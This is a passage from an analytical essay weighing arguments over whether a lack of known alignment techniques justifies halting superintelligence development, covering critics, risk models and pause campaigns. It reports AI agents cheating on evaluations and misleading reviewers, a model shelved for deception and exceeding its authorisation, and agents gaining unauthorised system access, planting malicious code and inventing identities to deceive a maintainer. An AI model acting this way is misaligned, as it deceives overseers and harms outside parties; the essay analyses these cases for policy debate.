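Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope came to nearly the opposite conclusion in "AI is easy to control" (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They compare AI systems with people, whom societies manage to control fairly well with crude tools. Developers can look inside a neural network, adjust its connections, and replay the same situation a thousand times with small changes, none of which parents can do with a child's brain.

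Belrose and Pope think this access makes a hidden plot unlikely. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network to improve performance, so if part of the network were scheming, training would tend to repurpose that part's weights for the task. They also think human values are easy to learn. Small children learn basic morality, and AI systems learn from a huge amount of text by people who mostly share it, so a system would probably learn it well before it could plan a takeover. They find jailbreaks, the tricks users use to make chatbots break their rules, rather reassuring because a human is still in control.

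Belrose and Pope's argument about access is a strong reply to the claim that training can't shape a model's motives at all, but a weaker reply to the claim that developers lack the abilities needed to make AI safe. Developers can have access to every weight without understanding what the weights do. Training removes a scheme the model isn't acting on only if the scheme lowers the model's score, and a model with the wrong goal that found good behaviour useful would score just as well. It is also unclear which systems Belrose and Pope had in mind. One commenter on Byrnes's response was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, and worried only about systems far beyond that. Someone could agree with almost everything Belrose and Pope say about those language models and still think that nobody knows how to align the far smarter systems.

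Pope has also attacked the analogy with evolution. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that in September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise but its values do not. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Each generation of animals had to learn nearly everything afresh until humans began to pass on what they had learned, and knowledge then accumulated much faster than genes could change. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, he argues, because developers already train on the accumulated knowledge. If he is right, Yudkowsky relies most heavily on a case that was peculiar to biology.

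The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a better comparison, in which people breed an intelligent species for friendliness. If careful and intelligent breeders kept supervising the process, he thought, it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. Natural selection had no such supervisor and no goal. A reader of the 2025 book complained that it left this objection unanswered, although Yudkowsky had called Christiano's piece making it a solid contribution. The comparison puts the point of failure much later, perhaps late enough for well-behaved AI systems to help with the next stage, though it does not show that the process would hold for a superintelligence.

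*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists several of the main criticisms of the book. One is Joe Carlsmith's "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", whose title points to a gap in the book's reasoning. Training may well produce a system with strange goals, but it doesn't follow that the system would want to take over the world. Yudkowsky would answer that almost any goal, pursued competently enough, gives a system reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. Much then depends on whether trained systems pursue goals that relentlessly, and the evolution analogy provides little evidence about that.

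In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. Defenders reply that today's systems probably know that they couldn't survive on their own or take over, so even a badly misaligned one would have little reason to try. If so, both sides would expect good behaviour now. This is a fair reply, but it limits how MIRI can use bad behaviour as evidence. Scher and colleagues cite models that lie and exploit loopholes as evidence that training does not produce robust alignment. If those failures raise the probability that the premise is true, probability theory requires that success in removing them lower it, at least a little.

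The most practical objection comes from people who train the models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Developers have released many versions, each somewhat more capable than the last, and have had many chances to find and fix mistakes. On this view, they don't have to get from harmless chatbots to superintelligence in one attempt. Yudkowsky answers that there must still be a first system able to defeat humanity, however small the step up to it. But if the last correctable version is nearly as capable as the first uncorrectable one, what developers learned from it will probably still apply. It may not if AI research by AI produces a jump in capability. Leike's hope therefore depends on gradual progress, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

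### Ten out of ten failures

Scher and colleagues support their pessimism by pointing to easier problems that developers have failed to solve, such as jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way). In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported progress on all three, and on seven other failures including sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents did most of the work, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

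For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

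closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method had to work on all of them. Other rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, using benchmark data or noticeably damaging the model's general abilities.

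The best-ranked method beat the untrained baseline for all ten failures on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held up on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is rather unfair to the humans. The 28 researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures but couldn't revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

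"Ten out of ten" means that the agents reduced every failure, some only modestly. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed less than a third of the gap. The main target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, the kind of misleading result Yudkowsky would expect from relying on a score. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had re-run the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

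A smaller trial was closer to the situation people worry about. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, scored 72%.

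These results weaken one of Scher and colleagues' supporting arguments, since some of the easier problems now look more tractable. They also count against any blanket claim that nobody can influence how a model behaves outside its training data. But they barely weaken the unverifiability claim, because each success depended on a benchmark or audit that could recognise the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have no target for a failure that first appears at the frontier and so has no benchmark. They also applied their methods afresh to the larger models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained to be honest stays honest as it grows more capable. Nor did they check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

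### The failures of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) adds that the model had improved in other ways, including by being less lazy, and that OpenAI means to train the underlying model further for later versions. Neither account gives the number of tests or how often the model failed them, so it is hard to judge how bad the problem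 was.

Leike's supporters can reasonably call this a success, because the tests found a fault and the company held the model back. Believers in the knowledge gap point to the fact that the newer model was worse. A wealthy company with every commercial reason to make an obedient product had made one that was less honest about its work than the last, and it found the fault by testing the finished model instead of preventing it by design. Both sides are right. The episode shows that tests can catch some misalignment in a model that isn't hiding it well, but not how many models would pass by hiding it better.

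Anthropic's experience fits the optimists' view less well. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic's agents gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It couldn't find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased in its released models over time, and it thinks changes to its training were responsible. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether it will break the rules to solve it. This is the incremental repair that Leike describes, but it came after the failure, and the method works only while failures of this kind are survivable.

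Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, and the attack fits either side's account. It may belong to the adoption gap, as a failure to apply known practices that better discipline would have prevented. According to *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, from UA.News, OpenAI is now reviewing how it isolates test systems, grants internet access, handles passwords and monitors its agents. Security engineers have understood most of those tasks for decades. OpenAI has also introduced monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

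It may also show that nobody knew how to train the agents to stay within bounds. An OpenAI employee who works on agent safety wrote that the past months had been "hell" for the safety team, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) links this to models becoming more capable and harder to control. UA.News reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Some of the tasks were badly configured or impossible, which is again a fault in the practice, but a trustworthy agent given an impossible task should give up or ask for help.

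The two readings are compatible. A better-sealed test environment would have stopped the attack without making the agents any more willing to respect its limits. That may be enough for current systems, and the value of *e* for this kind of accident could be quite high. Yudkowsky thinks better sealing would be useless against a superintelligence, because he expects containment to work only on relatively weak systems. Containment depends on the people who run it, and a sufficiently capable AI could manipulate them in ways they wouldn't understand.

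### What the laboratories say about their plans

OpenAI published a plan for aligning a superintelligence in 2022, though critics sometimes say that AI companies have none. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, wrote up their reaction. They strongly supported OpenAI's decision to state its plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to state theirs, but they disagreed with OpenAI about whether the plan would work. Bensinger described the plan as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI.

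Anthropic describes the problem as unfinished research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), published in April, raises the question of what the company will do "once models become smarter than us" and names scalable oversight as the field meant to find the answer. The field's basic difficulty is that current techniques rely on people to judge a model's work, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability is easier to measure. These statements concede the uncertainty claim almost completely, but they don't concede that today's techniques would fail. Many researchers who work on scalable oversight expect to solve the problem by ordinary experiment.

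## Why missing knowledge is taken to require a halt

Many people who build frontier models agree that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and they keep building. These positions are consistent. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work, and made them safer partly by learning from the patients who died. Anyone who argues that missing knowledge requires a halt has to explain why AI is different.

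### Five premises

Pieced together from MIRI's writings, the case for a halt goes like this:

1. No technique known today is enough to make superintelligence safe.
2. Unless development stops, nobody will find one before somebody builds a superintelligence.
3. If the superintelligence turns out to be unsafe, nobody will be able to undo the damage.
4. Partial measures, such as better tests and tighter security, remove little of the risk.
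5. Governments can obtain a halt and keep it for long enough.

Therefore governments should stop the development of more capable general AI.

If an existing technique were enough, the obvious policy would be to make every developer use it. Belrose and Pope come closest to thinking that one is enough, since they believe ordinary training already gives developers a good deal of control. But Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger is the power a superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, whether or not the system itself goes rogue. Someone who agrees with him could want a halt even if alignment were solved.

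A halt would waste years if research would find a sufficient technique in time without one. OpenAI's former Superalignment team hoped to find one by having AI do the alignment research, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team still does. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. They worry that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while AGIs strong enough to solve it would be dangerous to build.

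If people could recover from a failed superintelligence, they could learn from the failure, as they did with anaesthetics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society can limit and absorb the harm. Their essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is probably the best-developed case against treating AI as an impending superintelligence.

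The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt is the firmest opponent of partial measures. In *Scientific American*'s *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he argues that any solution will have leaks that a superintelligence will exploit, so safety work merely encourages developers to continue. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told him that nothing is perfect, but some things are "good enough". Even Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work Hunt relies on, thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt's own guess was an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. With eight billion lives at stake, raising the chance by one percentage point would save 80 million on average, so on Yampolskiy's estimate partial measures are well worth having unless something better is available.

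A halt is the better option only if it is achievable. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one, though they believe leaders who understood the danger would act. If no government could obtain or keep a halt, the argument's other premises would describe a disaster but give no way to avoid it.

The argument doesn't require certainty about all five premises, but doubt about each one lowers the chance that all of them are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and thought them independent would give only a 33% chance to all five being true. The premises probably aren't independent, since several depend on how hard alignment is, so the combined chance would be somewhat higher.

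### A halt that may fail

The chance of getting a halt can go into the earlier risk model, in which *p* is the chance of catastrophe without safety practices and full enforcement of the best known practices leaves a risk of *p*(1 − *e*). The extension is again only an illustration. Let *h* be the chance that a halt happens and lasts until research has improved the practices from *e* to *e*′. Assume that a failed halt leaves the full risk *p*. Then

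risk when trying for a halt = *hp*(1 − *e*′) + (1 − *h*)*p* = *p*(1 − *he*′).

With *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.2 and *e*′ = 0.9, this comes to 0.41. Trying for a halt beats full enforcement only if *e* is below *he*′, which is 0.18 here. The break-even value is very sensitive to *h*:

| Chance that the halt succeeds (*h*) | Risk when trying for a halt | The halt attempt wins if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|
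| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.410 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.72 |

Someone who thinks today's practices would remove a tenth of the risk should prefer attempting a halt if the attempt's chance of success is above about 11%. The case for attempting a halt therefore depends on its chance of success as well as on the inadequacy of known practices. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment but even more pessimistic about diplomacy should work on enforcement.

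This comparison is unfair to the halt in one way, because it treats enforcement as certain and the halt as unlikely. If governments had only an even chance of achieving full enforcement, and failure again left the full risk, the halt attempt would be the better option for any *e* below 0.36. Campaigners can also ask for both. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and governments enforce known practices whether or not the halt succeeds. Enforcement alone leaves a risk of 0.45, and adding the halt attempt lowers it to 0.37. The two aims conflict only if they compete for the same money, staff or political goodwill, or if pursuing one makes the other harder to get.

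Other simplifications favour the halt. Enforcement may also provide more time, because tests and licence reviews slow developers down. If *e* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 during those delays, enforcement would leave a risk of 0.35, lower than the halt attempt's 0.41.

The most generous assumption is that a failed halt does no harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move underground or to less scrupulous countries, or into the military if there were an exemption for national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capabilities could leap when it ended. If a failed halt raised the risk from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall risk of trying would be 0.49, and the attempt would be worth making only if *e* were below 0.02. So a campaigner needs a view of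 what a failed or half-kept halt would look like, as well as of the chance of success.

### Whether a 10% chance is enough

MIRI also makes an argument that requires much less confidence that disaster will happen. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should make governments halt AI development. They compare this with the nuclear industry, where societies take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Someone who thinks alignment will probably go well can still accept this argument if they can't confidently rule out failure.

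Prominent people in the field often give estimates of 10% or more. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10 to 20%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, however, and an extremely bad outcome need not be extinction.

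Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such numbers in policy. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no past record or precise model from which to calculate the odds of AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. In the meantime, they argue, a liberal state should avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

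They are right that the 10% is a judgement and not a measurement, but a figure of 0.1% would be a judgement too. The asteroid comparison also overlooks that astronomers could watch YR4 without bringing it closer, whereas developers learn about very capable AI largely by building more capable AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six theses, including that speculative risks should get low priority.

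The 10% argument has a different weakness, because a halt may not meet its standard either. With *p* = 0.1 in the model above, a halt attempt with a one-in-five chance of success still leaves a risk of 8.2%. Even a successful halt leaves a 1% risk when development resumes, if the improved practices remove nine tenths of the risk. Both figures are far above the limit implied by the nuclear comparison. If every option is unacceptable, governments have to choose the least bad one, which means they also have to consider the disadvantages of a halt.

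### What waiting would cost

Bostrom compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, then launching it at once gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

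(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, which is still well above MIRI's 10%.

The length of a halt also matters, as a rough calculation shows. At 170,000 deaths a day, a tenth of the world's eight billion people would die in about 13 years. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and a halt would completely remove a 10% extinction risk, then a halt of more than 13 years would lose more of today's lives than it saved. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

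Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The initial risk *p*₀ shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. The delay that maximises the expected years of life for people now alive is

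*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some values, worked out from the formula:

| Initial risk | Research cuts the risk by 2% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no delay | no delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 30 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

By this count, a 10% risk justifies no delay unless research cuts the risk by at least a fifth each year. Near-certain doom justifies a long wait, but if research is slow, the best choice under the model is to launch after 30 years with a 54% chance of killing everyone, which few people would accept. The results are also sensitive to the model's assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the middle entry in the 2% column changes from no delay to about 22 years.

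The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this, and he warns at the head of the online version that a full verdict would need to include other important factors. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, and he argued in 2003 that on a view that counts them, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

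Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, answer that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the sick people a fast launch is meant to save. This answer works well if disaster is nearly certain, but poorly if the chance is 10%. They also say that medical research can continue during a halt with the help of narrow AI, and that the dying can have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. The point about medicine is stronger, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile.

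The 10% argument therefore needs a further premise to support a halt of decades. Its defenders can give weight to future generations, doubt that superintelligence would deliver the cures, or argue that the risk is much higher than 10%, though this last option requires the confident pessimism that the argument was meant to avoid.

### Whether society could recover

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capable systems must gain catastrophic power. They would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, where a system could do harm. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or for phishing, but email filters and browser protections can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. They expect such defences to work against misaligned AI as well as against criminals.

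They also expect organisations to notice most misaligned systems early, because a system has to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible, for example, the owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. They consider systems that only pretend to be aligned an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help expose them.

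They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, for the shocks that get through. They contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they think creates single points of failure. Their objection also applies to a halt. If a halt is the only defence, one leaked model or one much cheaper training method could defeat it, and no one would be prepared.

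AI Futures Project disputes that trust will come slowly. One study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution's involvement, even though hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool. The group thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, above all the AI companies. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this objection, since nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with access to the company. But people noticed the attack and tightened their controls, which is how resilience is meant to work.

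Scher and colleagues reply that defence will sometimes lose. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may make attack cheap and defence impossibly hard. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may act first. For example, AI may be able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them all. They also expect superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapon, and think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose there were 20 such technologies, each with an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against. The chance of at least one would be 64%, although someone or something would still have to use it to cause a catastrophe.

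In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. When the first internet worms spread, the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a time, and they think AI could upset it again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They still prefer resilience because competitors can match frontier models within months, so restrictions gain little time. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

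This is persuasive for harms that leave most of society intact. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, for example. But if a superintelligence took control, nobody would be in a position to adapt, and DNA screening wouldn't change that. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this won't happen, because they don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. So their disagreement with MIRI is more about whether superintelligence in MIRI's sense is possible than about how resilient society is.

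Preparing for both possibilities at once is hard. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also think that restricting AI to contain a superintelligence would concentrate power and make ordinary harms worse. Other measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help either way, and they hope both camps can agree on those.

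### Why not pause later?

Scher and colleagues think a government would act too late if it let development continue until the danger was clearer, an approach similar to the idea behind responsible scaling policies. Since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, a clear sign might come only after developers have trained the dangerous model.

A halt would be harder to enforce once somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe. The draft treaty mainly restricts training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Governments would then also have to control who runs the model, which would require much more intrusive inspection. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms that made limits on chips less useful.

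Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. There would be more chips in more places, governments might have built large secret facilities, and algorithms would be better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the most their treaty would allow, would take 10²² in a little over four years. The treaty requires no approval or monitoring below 10²². Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

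Bostrom comes to a different conclusion because he expects the most useful safety work to happen late. Researchers can study only AGI's predecessors until it exists, but then they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that people who sit through an early pause may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good.

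Bostrom's model places the risk of catastrophe at launch. It assumes that developers can study a system capable of AGI in a laboratory for a year or two without losing control of it or having it stolen. If MIRI is right that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous as soon as anyone runs it, much of the danger would come before Bostrom's pause begins. Bostrom and MIRI both doubt that a single developer or country could keep up a pause for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bostrom puts the leading developer's margin at a few months, so his late pause might also need international cooperation arranged in advance.

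The claim that nobody can see the danger coming is awkward because it could be made at any time. It applied just as well in March 2023, when Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in TIME, and developers have since trained many stronger models without a catastrophe. MIRI can rightly reply that this tells us little about the first model able to defeat humanity, but it could give that reply in any year, whatever had happened. The argument that a halt gets harder to enforce is more useful because people can check it by counting chips and measuring how quickly the cost of training falls. If chips keep multiplying and training keeps getting cheaper, a government that thinks it may one day want a halt has a reason to act early, even if it doesn't know which model will be dangerous.

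## What pause campaigns and bills ask for, and on what grounds

Campaigners and legislators have asked for halts lasting from six months to forever. Many of them argue that no known safety technique is sufficient, but few rely on that reason alone. If somebody solved alignment and convinced everyone of it, people who fear mass unemployment or the power of AI companies would still want a halt, and only those with no other reason would drop the demand.

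The condition for ending a pause also matters. If no known safety technique is sufficient, a pause that ends on a fixed date, or as soon as an agency has written its rules, may end with nobody any closer to making superintelligence safe.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the best-known request for a pause in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories of its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium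 Act*. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

The signatories came close to the knowledge-gap premise when they complained that nobody, including the makers, could understand or reliably control the newest systems. But six months is long enough to agree on protocols and far too short for the research MIRI has in mind. The plan makes most sense if, once competition stopped for a while, experts could write adequate rules from what they already knew or could soon learn. In the risk model, the letter would mainly have raised *a*, the share of known practices that developers apply. A week later, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME, partly complaining that the letter asked for too little.

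The letter can also support a much longer stop. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, which sets no upper limit, and the signatories wanted protocols that would make advanced systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If MIRI is right, nobody could have written such protocols in 2023, and a government that applied that standard would have had to keep extending the pause.

PauseAI, an international protest and lobbying group, wants to ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to make them safe and can control them democratically. PauseAI (2024) counts a system as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the compute threshold is slightly stricter than a limit at GPT-4's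 level. The capability test would cover a strong model trained with little compute, but it requires predicting what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it.

Under PauseAI's plan, every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve deployments after red-teaming and capability tests. It would also approve training runs for models above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. For models between that size and GPT-4's level, this would be ordinary licensing based on known practices. Above GPT-4's level, developers could train a model only if they could guarantee its safety. No safety practice can provide that guarantee today, so the agency would be enforcing a halt on training above that level.

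PauseAI adds that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems. Taken literally, its demand for a guarantee is stricter than anything Yudkowsky asks for, so a campaigner who insists on a guarantee may have to oppose a system that Yudkowsky would be relieved to see.

Stop AI, a US protest group that uses civil disobedience, asks for a permanent ban. The current lack of a sufficient safety technique can't justify this alone, because people may find one later. Justifying a permanent ban requires either the stronger claim that nobody could ever make superintelligence safe, as Hunt believes, or a reason to reject even safe superintelligence. Stop AI gives both kinds of reason, warning of extinction and of mass job losses.

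In its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns mostly in Britain, proposed that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would use the time to set up institutions and develop a science that would keep powerful AI under control. Twenty years is a guess at how long this would take. If the science took 40 years, the reasons for the ban would still hold when the ban expired.

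ControlAI has since made a much milder request of British politicians, asking them to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Some supporters go further. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues for a prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) reasons that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This restates the knowledge-gap premise for people who worry more about power than about machine learning. The argument is less persuasive to a government that thinks it could control the technology but its rivals could not.

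FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The consensus condition follows from the premise that no known safety technique suffices, while the public support condition would still apply if a technical solution were found.

The 2023 letter targeted the next model after GPT-4, whereas the Statement targets only superintelligence. Someone could sign the Statement and keep training larger models, as long as they didn't regard the next one as a superintelligence. The Statement also doesn't specify a compute threshold or an agency, which probably made it easier to sign. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a UK parliamentary debate of January 2026 in which a speaker said that 800 prominent figures and more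 than 100,000 other people had made what appears to be the same call.

### Reasons that would survive a technical solution

Solving alignment would worsen one of the problems that campaigners worry about, because a company with an aligned superintelligence would have a very powerful and obedient system. PauseAI therefore argues that even a controllable superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country, and would allow one only under strong democratic control. Nielsen similarly worries about the power that superintelligence would give people.

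A halt is one remedy for concentrated power, but governments have others, including competition law, public ownership and licences with conditions. These would be enough if the state stayed stronger than the company. But if a superintelligence let its owner ignore the state, these remedies would come too late, and the case for halting development beforehand would be almost as strong as it is for a system that nobody can control.

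Supporters of the argument from democratic consent object to a few executives deciding to risk everyone's lives, whatever the size of the risk. The argument therefore does not depend on an estimate of *e*, the share of the risk that known practices would remove. However, voters could consent to a superintelligence that nobody knew how to make safe, which is a problem for anyone who also believes in the knowledge gap. It is less of a problem for FLI's Statement, which requires both scientific consensus on safety and public support.

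Job losses are a weaker reason for a halt than the risk of extinction. A well-aligned system might replace more workers than an unreliable one, so a technical solution to alignment would not protect their jobs. But governments can still respond to unemployment with taxes, benefits and retraining, and change those policies if they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is therefore much more convincing when applied to unemployment than to extinction.

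In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill combines many of these reasons, and its findings cover jobs as well as catastrophe. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, have allied against data centres.

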